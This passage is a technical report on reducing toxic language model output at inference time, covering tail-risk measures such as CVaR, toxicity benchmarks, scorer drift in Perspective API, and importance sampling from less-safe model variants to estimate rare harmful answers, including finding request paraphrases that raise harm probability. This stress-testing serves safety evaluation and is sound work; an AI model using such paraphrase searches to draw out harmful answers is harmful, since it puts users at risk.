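# Risk-aware interventions on language model outputs to reduce toxic text

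## Output distributions, interventions and measures of risk

A language model assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text. Chatbots and other text generators draw words from those probabilities one at a time, and a small share of the probability nearly always falls on insults, slurs, threats or dangerous instructions. Risk-aware interventions reduce this share during generation without changing the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. Some lower the probability of particular words, some choose among complete answers, and some alter the intermediate numbers that the model computes to predict the next word. All of them can make text less fluent, make answers less helpful, and remove harmless text on some topics along with toxic text.

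Researchers use "risk-aware" in two senses. In some papers it means the designer has decided how much worse it is for a toxicity detector to miss a toxic text than to flag a harmless one. In others it means the designer limits the harm of the worst outputs instead of the average harm, an idea from finance.

### From tokens to whole responses

Models work with tokens rather than words. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a token as a word or part of a word, and count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. In their example, a model receives "So long and thanks for" and gives the next token "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. If the draw yields "all", the token is added to the context and the model computes a new distribution, in which "the" has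 a probability of 0.77. The probability of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

The same multiplication gives the probability of a response of any length. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁ to yₙ,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Here p is the base model, the language model before any intervention. "Output distribution" refers both to the probabilities of each next token and to the probabilities of whole responses, each the product of its token probabilities.

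None of these probabilities is zero. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) describe the last step of the computation. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the software exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so every text that can be written in tokens, including toxic text, keeps some probability unless someone cuts off the unlikely tokens.

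Suppose a model completing "My new neighbour is" gives "an" a probability of 0.05 and then "idiot" a probability of 0.002, so the insult has probability 0.0001. Someone who asks for a single completion will hardly ever see it, and greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, will never produce it. But among 10,000 sampled completions, the chance of at least one such insult is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Longer answers are also riskier. If each token of a 200-token answer has a 0.0001 chance of turning abusive, about 2% of answers will.

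Real models behave much like this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without using tricks to get round that training. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of models can also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked no worse than Qwen2.5-7B on few samples, but worse after 1,000. Some of the rise could come from errors by the automated judge, since a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests. However, the much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests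 that the judge was not that noisy. Ordinary users would see such answers less often, because the test requests were harmful by design. But Angell and colleagues point out that at a million queries a day, even a harm probability of one in a million means one harmful output a day on average.

### Where one can intervene

The most direct intervention changes the next-token distribution. Before each draw, it lowers the probability of tokens that lead towards toxic text, or sets it to zero, and rescales the distribution to sum to one. Zeroing "idiot" after "My new neighbour is an" removes the insult and multiplies the probability of every other next token by 1/0.998, a change too small to notice. Methods of this kind need access to the logits or token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. They must also judge unfinished text, which is harder because a harmless word such as "an"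 may be followed by "idiot".

Acting on whole responses avoids that difficulty. The simplest method, best-of-N, samples N complete answers and returns the one that a separate model scores best, so it works even when the user can see only text. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) stresses that this method is limited to answers the base model produces. If 90% of the answers to a prompt are toxic, eight samples will all be toxic 43% of the time. Segment-level methods fall between the two, acting on one coherent stretch of text at a time.

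A rule for whole responses can in principle be translated into an equivalent rule for tokens, but this requires a sum over every possible continuation of the text, which is infeasible for any real model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They choose a single number that sets how heavily a harm score counts against a helpfulness score. For methods that select whole responses, that number has an exact meaning as the solution of an optimisation problem with a limit on expected harm. When they use the same number in a token-by-token method, they describe the result as a heuristic.

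The remaining place to intervene is inside the network. A model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*, train small classifiers, called probes, to recognise undesirable text from the activations, and change the activations when a probe detects it. The later layers then compute different logits, which changes the output distribution, but one cannot tell from the edit which tokens will gain or lose probability. *GrAInS* (2025) also distinguishes decoding methods, which operate entirely at the output layer, from steering methods, which manipulate hidden activations.

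Retraining changes a model's weights, and therefore its output distribution in every later use. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, list the usual objections to retraining: it is expensive, it can reduce a model's general abilities, and developers must repeat it whenever the goal or the base model changes. Retraining can also be risk-aware. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model on a tail objective of the kind defined below. In this report, whether a method counts as an intervention depends on when it acts, regardless of the measure of risk it uses.

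Blocking uses a classifier to inspect the prompt or the finished response and stop it if the predicted risk is too high. Einbinder and colleagues observe that this does not determine what the model should write instead. The boundary between blocking and selecting among whole responses is a little blurred, because a selection method may abstain, returning nothing when no candidate passes its safety test. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, note that a system can meet any limit on risk by declining to answer every prompt. A low risk figure therefore means little unless one also knows how many prompts the system answered.

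### KL divergence

Since an intervention can also disturb harmless text, designers want a number for how far the output distribution has moved. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. With p′ for the distribution after the intervention,

KL(p′ ‖ p) = Σ p′(y) × log( p′(y) / p(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The order of the two matters. Written this way round, the removal of a response costs a finite amount, while a response that p′ can produce and p cannot makes the divergence infinite. The formula applies equally to a single next-token distribution, and the divergence for whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the texts that p′ produces.

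Suppose a filter accepts a share a of the base model's responses, drops the others and renormalises. Every surviving probability grows by the factor 1/a, so every logarithm in the sum equals log(1/a), and the divergence is −log a. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety retraining, proves that no other distribution confined to the accepted responses is closer to the original. Removing the insult with probability 0.0001 therefore requires a divergence of at least about 0.0001, using natural logarithms. Removing the worst 5% of responses requires at least 0.051, and removing 99% of responses requires at least 4.6.

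Removing rare toxic text therefore changes the output distribution very little by this measure, provided that one can recognise the text. If an intervention against rare toxicity produces a divergence of 2, nearly all of that divergence must come from changes other than removing toxicity. The divergence does not measure whether those changes did any harm, and replacing "hello" with "hi" in every answer can produce a larger divergence than deleting every slur.

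Many methods include KL divergence in their optimisation problem. Einbinder and colleagues look for the next-token distribution closest to the base model's among those that never lead to a state with too low a chance of ending safely. Chittepu and colleagues maximise a helpfulness score minus a multiple of the divergence, while keeping expected harm within a set limit. However, expected harm is a mean, which can fall for reasons that have little to do with the outputs people worry about.

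### Mean, VaR and CVaR

Let the loss L be the harm score of an output, where a higher score means more harm. L is random because it depends on which prompt arrives and which response is sampled. Chen and colleagues also include disagreement among human raters as a source of randomness. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines a tail jointly by the model, the metric and the distribution of prompts, so a claim about a model's tail risk must also specify the metric and the prompt distribution. It also matters which distribution the tail belongs to. *SHARP* (2026), which compares models on social harm, computes one loss per prompt and looks at the worst 5% of prompts. Angell and colleagues estimate a separate probability of harm for each prompt.

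Value-at-risk (VaR) at level β is the β-quantile of the loss, the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least β. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1−β share of outputs. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) show how to minimise CVaR for investment portfolios and give 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the common levels of β.

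In an invented sample of 100 outputs, 95 score 0.02, four score 0.5 and one scores 0.9. The mean is (95 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.5 + 0.9)/100 = 0.048. VaR at 0.95 is 0.02, since 95 of the 100 outputs do not exceed that score. CVaR at 0.95 is the average score of the worst five outputs, (4 × 0.5 + 0.9)/5 = 0.58. Two interventions would change this sample differently. Intervention A lowers the scores of the 95 mild outputs to 0 and leaves the other five unchanged. Intervention B lowers only the worst output's score, to 0.02.

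| | Mean | VaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.048 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Intervention A | 0.029 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Intervention B | 0.039 | 0.02 | 0.404 |

Intervention A is better than B when measured by the mean, but B is better when measured by CVaR, which A does not improve. VaR gives the same ranking as the mean because B only changes the region above the quantile, and changes there do not affect VaR.

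CVaR seems to require two steps, first finding the quantile and then averaging beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that one can do both at once:

CVaR = minimum over q of { q + E[(L − q)₊] / (1 − β) },

where (L − q)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds q, or zero if it does not. The reason is easy to see from a small increase in q. The first term grows by that increase, and the second term shrinks by the same increase times P(L > q)/(1 − β). The two effects cancel when P(L > q) equals 1 − β, which is to say when q has reached the VaR.

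In the example, q = 0 gives 0.048/0.05 = 0.96, which is above the minimum. At q = 0.02 the average excess is 0.028, so the expression equals 0.02 + 0.56 = 0.58. It stays at 0.58 until q = 0.5, then rises to 0.9 at q = 0.9. As the theorem states, the minimum, 0.58, is the CVaR, and the left end of the flat stretch, q = 0.02, is the VaR. The formula is useful in practice because it turns a tail average into the minimum of an ordinary average, and the expression is convex in q, so an optimiser can adjust q and the intervention together. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to track the tail of a stream of outputs whose character may shift over time.

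Tied scores can make the CVaR easy to miscalculate. After intervention B, 96 outputs score 0.02, and the worst five consist of the four at 0.5 plus one of those 96. The CVaR is the average of these five, 0.404. Averaging only the scores strictly above the VaR gives 0.5, and averaging all scores at or above it gives 0.039, the mean of all the outputs. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives the general rule, which is to include only as much of the tied group as the tail needs, if necessary a fraction of one outcome. The 1999 paper had assumed there were no such ties, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extended the theory to cover them. This matters for language models because *SHARP* prints the "at or above" definition, which is correct for continuous scores, but the judge that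 Angell and colleagues used has only five possible grades, so nearly all its scores are tied.

The mean, VaR and CVaR all belong to one family, the distortion risk measures. Line up the outcomes from mildest to worst and write F⁻¹(u) for the loss at position u, where u runs from 0 to 1. A distortion risk measure is a weighted average of these quantiles,

R = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) dψ(u),

with weights ψ that are never negative and add up to one. Equal weight everywhere gives the mean, all the weight at β gives VaR, and equal weight from β to 1 gives CVaR. Other choices are open. Sarykalin and colleagues recommend mixtures of CVaR at several levels where the extreme tail is hard to model. Since the mean is just CVaR at level 0, half the mean plus half the CVaR at 0.95 is one such mixture, and it gives 0.30 for intervention A and 0.22 for B.

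Notation varies between papers. Sarykalin and colleagues write α for the level called β here. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, a smaller α puts more weight on the worst outcomes, whereas a smaller β puts less weight on them.

### Two senses of "risk-aware"

When Nguyen and colleagues call their probes risk-aware, the risk in question is that of a wrong classification. A miss lets a toxic text through. A false alarm leads the method to edit a harmless text, which may then lose its meaning. They train each probe to minimise

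false-alarm rate + w × miss rate,

where the designer picks the weight w (their paper writes α). Suppose one probe has a false-alarm rate of 0.02 and a miss rate of 0.20, while another has 0.15 and 0.10. With w = 1 the totals are 0.22 and 0.25, and the first probe wins. With w = 2 they are 0.42 and 0.35, and the second wins. No quantile of harm appears anywhere in this. Each training text carries a label of desirable or undesirable, so missing a mildly rude text counts exactly as much as missing a vicious one.

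In the second sense, a method is risk-aware if it limits or minimises VaR, CVaR or another measure of the tail of L's distribution after the intervention. Chen and colleagues (2025) do this by calibrating a threshold on scored examples so that the chosen measure stays below a target.

Success in the first sense does not guarantee success in the second. Suppose that, among the same 100 outputs, a detector catches four of the five toxic ones and the intervention lowers their scores to 0.02. The miss rate is 20% whichever output the detector misses, but CVaR at 0.95 falls to 0.116 if it misses one of the outputs at 0.5 and only to 0.196 if it misses the one at 0.9.

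### When a tail average suits harm

The argument for CVaR starts with the rarity of toxic output. A mean mostly reflects the normal text, so Chen and colleagues reject it. They also consider VaR inadequate because it ignores everything beyond the quantile. If the worst output in the sample rose from 0.9 to 1, VaR would not change. There is also a moral objection to the mean, which lets slightly politer wording in 95 answers offset one vicious answer, with no benefit to the person who receives the vicious one. This reasoning is weaker where the harm is mild and cumulative. If the 0.02 represents a faint condescension that every user meets every day, intervention A may well be better.

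A more practical objection is that the tail contains little data. At β = 0.95, CVaR averages only five of 100 sampled outputs. If the scorer had given the worst output 0.5 instead of 0.9, CVaR would have dropped from 0.58 to 0.5, but the mean only from 0.048 to 0.044. Sarykalin and colleagues report that estimates of VaR are statistically more stable than estimates of CVaR, and that CVaR can do relatively poorly on new data if the model of the tail is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper on shifting streams, the error term in the guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T outputs, whereas the error term in comparable guarantees for the mean typically shrinks faster, as 1/T.

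Lowering the level β bases the estimate on more data but averages the worst cases with milder ones. If losses are never negative, setting q = 0 in the formula shows that CVaR at 0.95 is at most twenty times the mean. If one output in 10,000 has a loss of 1 and the others have a loss of 0, CVaR at 0.95 is only 0.002. Raising β to 0.9999 brings it to 1, but a sample of 10,000 outputs then contains, on average, only one case from which to estimate it. Harms as rare as many of those that Angell and colleagues found therefore barely change CVaR at the customary levels.

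CVaR also depends on the scale of the score, and toxicity scores have no natural scale. Chen and colleagues remark that a sentence with a score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace and acceptable in a historical study. Averaging such scores assumes that the distances between them are meaningful. Suppose another invented intervention, C, lowers two of the four 0.5 scores to 0.02 and leaves the 0.9 score unchanged. CVaR at 0.95 is 0.404 for B and 0.388 for C, so C is slightly better. Squaring every score keeps all outputs in the same order of toxicity, but CVaR becomes 0.200 for B and 0.262 for C, so B is clearly better. The ranking by mean reverses in the same way. The ranking by VaR does not, because squaring the scores only squares the quantile. Anyone who sets a CVaR limit on toxicity therefore also accepts the scorer's scale, including the claim that 0.9 is worse than 0.5 by about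 as much as 0.5 is worse than 0.1.

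## How toxic output is measured

Research on toxic text has largely settled on the test and dataset published in *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, used an automatic classifier to score their toxicity from 0 to 1, and picked 25,000 from each quarter of that scale. They then cut each sentence in half and kept the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as a prompt. About 22,000 of these prompts are toxic and 77,000 are not. Studies of interventions mostly use the non-toxic prompts, to measure how often a model continues harmless text with toxic text.

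### The standard test

For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Gehman and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens that covers 90% of the probability. A scorer rates each continuation from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as toxic. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, expected maximum toxicity was 0.51 on harmless prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones, and toxicity probability was 0.48 on harmless prompts and 0.88 on toxic ones.

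Nucleus sampling removes some unlikely outputs before toxicity is measured. After "My new neighbour is an", the token "idiot" had a probability of 0.002 and would normally fall outside the set of most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. The test would then find no insults, while plain sampling would produce a few.

Expected maximum toxicity is one of the distortion risk measures. The chance that 25 independent scores all fall below position u, counting from mildest to worst, is u²⁵. For a single prompt, therefore,

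expected maximum = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) × 25u²⁴ du.

These weights put 72% of the total on the worst 5% of outputs and 22% on the worst 1%. In the invented sample of 100 outputs, the expected maximum of 25 draws is 0.46, compared with a mean of 0.048 and a CVaR at 0.95 of 0.58. Intervention A, which only made mild outputs milder, lowers the expected maximum to 0.45. Intervention B, which dealt with the worst output, lowers it to 0.33, so B scores better on this measure, as it does on CVaR. However, the expected maximum depends heavily on the number of draws. Without any prompt, GPT-2 had an expected maximum of 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100. Averaging the maxima over prompts also lets many small improvements offset one very toxic output, as any mean does.

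A model could get a perfect toxicity score by repeating one polite sentence, so papers also report fluency and diversity. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, measured both on 10,000 harmless prompts. Their measure of fluency is perplexity under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. For a continuation of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p_ref(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ),

where p_ref is the larger model's probability for each token. If every token had a probability of 1/25, the perplexity would be 25, which is about the value for unmodified GPT-2. For diversity they counted the distinct words, word pairs and word triples among the 25 continuations and divided by the length of the text. A sentence of 20 different words, repeated 25 times, would score 20/500 = 0.04 on single words, where GPT-2 scores 0.58.

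Very low perplexity can be a bad sign. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, list a method with a perplexity of 13, about half that of GPT-2, but its word-pair diversity is also lower, at 0.78 against 0.87. They suspect that such methods reuse a small set of safe continuations.

### Two meanings of toxicity probability

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes toxicity probability from toxic fraction. Toxicity probability is the chance that a prompt leads to at least one toxic continuation, and Gehman and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use the term the same way. Toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that are toxic. Toxicity probability depends on how many continuations are sampled per prompt. If 1% of a model's continuations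 are toxic, whatever the prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. With five continuations per prompt, as in the public benchmark HELM, it would be 5%. One cannot calculate either measure from the other without knowing how the toxic continuations are spread over prompts. If the toxicity probability is 22% with 25 continuations per prompt, the toxic fraction could be 1%, if every prompt carries the same risk, or 22%, if some prompts always lead to toxic text and the others never do.

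Other papers mix up the terms. The comparison table for RADIANT, a method of editing activations, has a column for toxicity probability, which the accompanying text defines as the fraction of toxic outputs. The table lists 0.25 for GPT-2, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.39. If a quarter of all outputs were toxic and spread even roughly evenly across prompts, nearly every prompt would have a maximum above 0.5, so the expected maximum would be higher than 0.39. The column therefore probably shows the chance that at least one of 25 outputs is toxic.

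Yidou-Weng and colleagues report 0.254 for GPT-2 and call it average toxicity in one table, a probability in another and maximum toxicity in the text. It must be a probability. PPLM, an older method that alters activations during generation, has a score of 0.518 under the "average" heading and an average maximum of 0.520. The average of 25 scores could be that close to their maximum only if nearly all of them were equal.

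The number of continuations can also differ within one table. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt from PPLM because it was so slow. They reported a toxicity probability of 0.17 on harmless prompts, against 0.48 for GPT-2 with 25 continuations. With 25 continuations, PPLM's toxicity probability could have been as high as 1 − 0.83²·⁵, or 0.37, so some of its apparent advantage may come from counting fewer outputs. When Liu and colleagues tested PPLM on a larger GPT-2 with 25 continuations, the advantage almost disappeared (0.518 against 0.520).

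Pozzobon and colleagues noticed that the original paper's cut-off for toxic text is a score of 0.5 or more, whereas its code counts only scores above 0.5. The difference hardly matters for continuous scores, but in the invented sample, where four outputs score exactly 0.5, it changes the toxicity probability from 72% to 22%.

### What the scorer measures

Researchers usually score toxicity with Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive people out of a conversation. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

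Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their own judgement and agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts generated by GPT-2. An error rate that high matters a great deal when a good intervention leaves only a few toxic outputs in a thousand.

They also read the score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. A score of 0.9 there means that toxic texts receive this score nine times as often as harmless ones. If only 1% of a model's outputs are toxic, but the outputs otherwise resemble the texts in Jigsaw's collection, a score of 0.9 raises the odds that an output is toxic from 1:99 to 9:99, which is a probability of about 8%. The score does not measure severity either, so a CVaR computed from Perspective scores averages the classifier's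 confidence over the worst cases, which is only loosely related to the amount of harm.

Perspective scores each text without its context and tends to give higher toxicity scores to some dialects and to texts that mention some groups. It also uses only the first 501 characters, which is enough for 20-token continuations, but a chatbot's answer can easily be several times longer than that limit.

Evaluation can also be circular when the same scorer helps build a method and then grades it. DAPT, a method Liu and colleagues used for comparison, trains a model further on the 2% of web documents that Perspective rated least toxic, and Perspective then scores the model's output. Hartmann and colleagues raise the same objection to DExperts, which adjusts next-token probabilities using two additional language models. Their objection seems too strong, since Liu and colleagues trained those models on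 comments that people had labelled, though the comments came from a Jigsaw competition. Liu and colleagues also asked human raters to compare outputs on 120 prompts. The raters chose DExperts as less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, so the improvement is not limited to Perspective's scores.

### Changing scores and the DExperts figures

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly without announcing every change. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although they report 49%. Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 in 2020 to 0.02, while several prompts with inventive swear words rose from 0.2 or less to above 0.5.

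Improvements to a toxicity scorer make old and new results incomparable, and no conversion factor can correct for this because the effect varies by model. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the 37 models in HELM, 13 had a different toxic fraction and 24 had a different rank, although the benchmark was only about six months old. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a recent intervention, fell from 0.332 to 0.236, but it compared less favorably with the other methods than before.

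Many benchmarks also make the mistake of rescoring the continuations while keeping the 2020 labels for the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than when both are rescored, especially on toxic prompts. This is probably because nearly half of the prompts labeled toxic in 2020 are harmless by the newer standard and lead to little toxic text.

The published figures for DExperts show how such scores get mixed. Each cell gives expected maximum toxicity and then toxicity probability, on harmless prompts.

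| Where the table appears | GPT-2 | PPLM | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.527 / 0.520 | 0.520 / 0.518 | 0.314 / 0.128 |
| Yidou-Weng and colleagues | 0.385 / 0.254 | 0.520 / 0.518 | 0.314 / 0.128 |
| Comparison table for RADIANT | 0.39 / 0.25 | 0.38 / 0.24 | 0.21 / 0.02 |

Yidou-Weng and colleagues report the same figures for DExperts and PPLM as the 2021 table, but a much lower figure for GPT-2, evidently from a newer version of the scorer. Taken at face value, their table implies that PPLM doubles GPT-2's toxicity probability. In the other two tables, PPLM leaves it almost unchanged.

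The figures 0.21 and 0.02 appeared earlier in *Goodtriever* (2023), a paper about another method of reducing toxicity. *Goodtriever* rescored old outputs for PPLM and several other methods but ran DExperts again with its own code, so the newer scorer may not explain the whole drop from 0.128 to 0.02. The perplexity of DExperts also changed, from 32.41 to 27.15. Perplexity does not depend on Perspective, so the new run must have produced different text or measured perplexity differently.

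DExperts reduces the toxicity probability of GPT-2 by 75%, 50% or 92%, depending on the table. The 75% and 92% are legitimate results, but they come from different runs and different versions of the scorer. The 50% is meaningless because it comes from dividing an old score by a new one. Comparing methods requires scoring all the texts with one version of the scorer and using the same prompts and the same number and length of continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring the outputs that other researchers have released and stating the date of every score. They advise treating results without released outputs as outdated.

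### After Perspective API

Jigsaw will keep Perspective API running until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but stopped accepting requests for access after February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but this archive cannot be used to score a new model's output. From January, a fair comparison between a new intervention and DExperts will require scoring the outputs of both with a different classifier.

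Several classifiers could replace Perspective. Detoxify is the most widely used open one, and researchers can keep a fixed copy. But its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and they warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's intent. OpenAI's free moderation service has the same weakness as Perspective, since OpenAI can replace the model behind it without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take the definition of harm as a written instruction, so a score is reproducible only if the researchers also publish the instruction. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open classifiers with a fixed version and calibrated scores.

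### Measuring rare harms

Twenty-five continuations per prompt are too few to reveal rare harms, even with a better scorer. If a prompt leads to toxic text once in 10,000 times, all 25 continuations will be harmless 99.75% of the time. A test with 10,000 prompts produces 250,000 outputs, which is enough to estimate the average rate but not to identify the prompts that carry a small risk.

Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per request and found many such prompts. They counted an answer as harmful if the judge graded it 0.75 or higher. The results for all five models follow.

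| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is a toxicity probability with 10,000 draws instead of 25, and it is just as easy to misread. If every request carried the same risk, Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% would correspond to only 1.3 harmful answers per 10,000. Its true average is higher because the risk varies between requests.

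Since 10,000 answers per request are expensive, Angell and colleagues turned to importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They draw answers from a less safe variant of the model, which produces harmful text more often, and reweight them to recover the probability under the original model. Let q be the distribution of the variant, and let h(y) be 1 if the judge considers answer y harmful and 0 if not. The probability of a harmful answer to request x is then

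Σ p(y | x) h(y) = Σ q(y | x) × [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ] × h(y),

since q cancels on the right. The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from q, so k such answers give the estimate

(1/k) × Σ [ p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x) ] × h(yᵢ).

Suppose the original model answers harmfully with probability 0.0001, and the variant makes each harmful answer 2,000 times as likely, which raises the total probability to 0.2. Of 500 answers from the variant, about 100 will be harmful. Each of these is weighted by 1/2,000, so the estimate for the original model is 100/500 × 1/2,000 = 0.0001. With 500 answers from the original model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

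In practice the weights differ from answer to answer. The method works badly if the variant rarely produces the harmful answers that the original model is most likely to give, because one such answer then gets a very large weight and dominates the estimate. If the variant can never produce them, the estimate misses them. The judge's false alarms can also distort the estimate more than usual. For example, if the variant refuses half as often as the original model, each refusal has a weight of 2. If the judge then wrongly flags one refusal among 500 answers, the estimate rises by 0.004, which is 40 times the true probability in the example.

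Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples. The direct estimates are rough when harmful answers are rare, since 10 in 10,000 is compatible with true rates from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, so it cannot confirm the smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

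With estimates that took less computation, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the riskiest paraphrase. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be an overestimate, but direct sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

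A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the outputs users will see. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating the risk for many requests and using the distribution to predict the highest risk among new ones. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If 1% of requests exceed τ, the chance is 63% for 100 requests. The prediction worked well when they estimated F from 30% of the paraphrases and tested it on the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every test request closely resembled one used to estimate F, and the risk would be harder to predict for real users' requests.

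## Reweighting the next token

Most methods that change next-token probabilities multiply each probability by a factor that depends on how safe the token is, then rescale them to sum to one. They differ mainly in how they obtain the factor. The factor has to reflect what may follow the token, since a harmless "an" can lead to "idiot". The natural choice is therefore the value V, the probability that the response will end up safe if the base model finishes it after that token.

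### The exponential tilt

Suppose one knows V(z) for every candidate next token z. Always choosing the token with the highest value would ignore what the model was going to write. A compromise is to look for the distribution q that maximises

Σ q(z) V(z) − (1/κ) × KL(q ‖ p),

which is the expected value minus a charge for moving away from the base model. The larger κ is, the smaller the charge. The solution is the tilt,

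p′(z) = p(z) × exp(κV(z)) / Z, with Z = Σ p(z) × exp(κV(z)).

The proof is short. Taking logarithms and solving for V gives V(z) = (1/κ) × [log(p′(z)/p(z)) + log Z]. Putting this into the objective turns it into

(1/κ) × [log Z − KL(q ‖ p′)].

Since log Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals p′, the tilt is the unique best choice. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) prove the same result in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, and Einbinder and colleagues call the solution the Gibbs policy. Both papers use λ in place of κ.

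Here is one step with three invented tokens and κ = 5. The last column shows a gentler rule, explained below.

| Token | Base probability | V | After the tilt | After multiplying by V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.941 | 0.813 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.058 | 0.183 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The exponentials are 115.6, 20.1 and 1.28. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 80.9, 5.02 and 0.064, and dividing these by their sum gives the tilted column. The expected value rises from 0.82 to 0.93, with a divergence of 0.19. Token C almost disappears, as it should, but token B loses 77% of its probability even though most responses that begin with it would have ended safely. The tilt depends only on differences in value, and the gap of 0.35 between A and B multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(5 × 0.35), or 5.8. Setting κ = 1 would leave B with a probability of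 0.20, and κ = 20 would give A more than 99.9%.

The objective averages V, so the tilt is not risk-aware in the sense of limiting the tail of the harm score.

### Multiplying by the value itself

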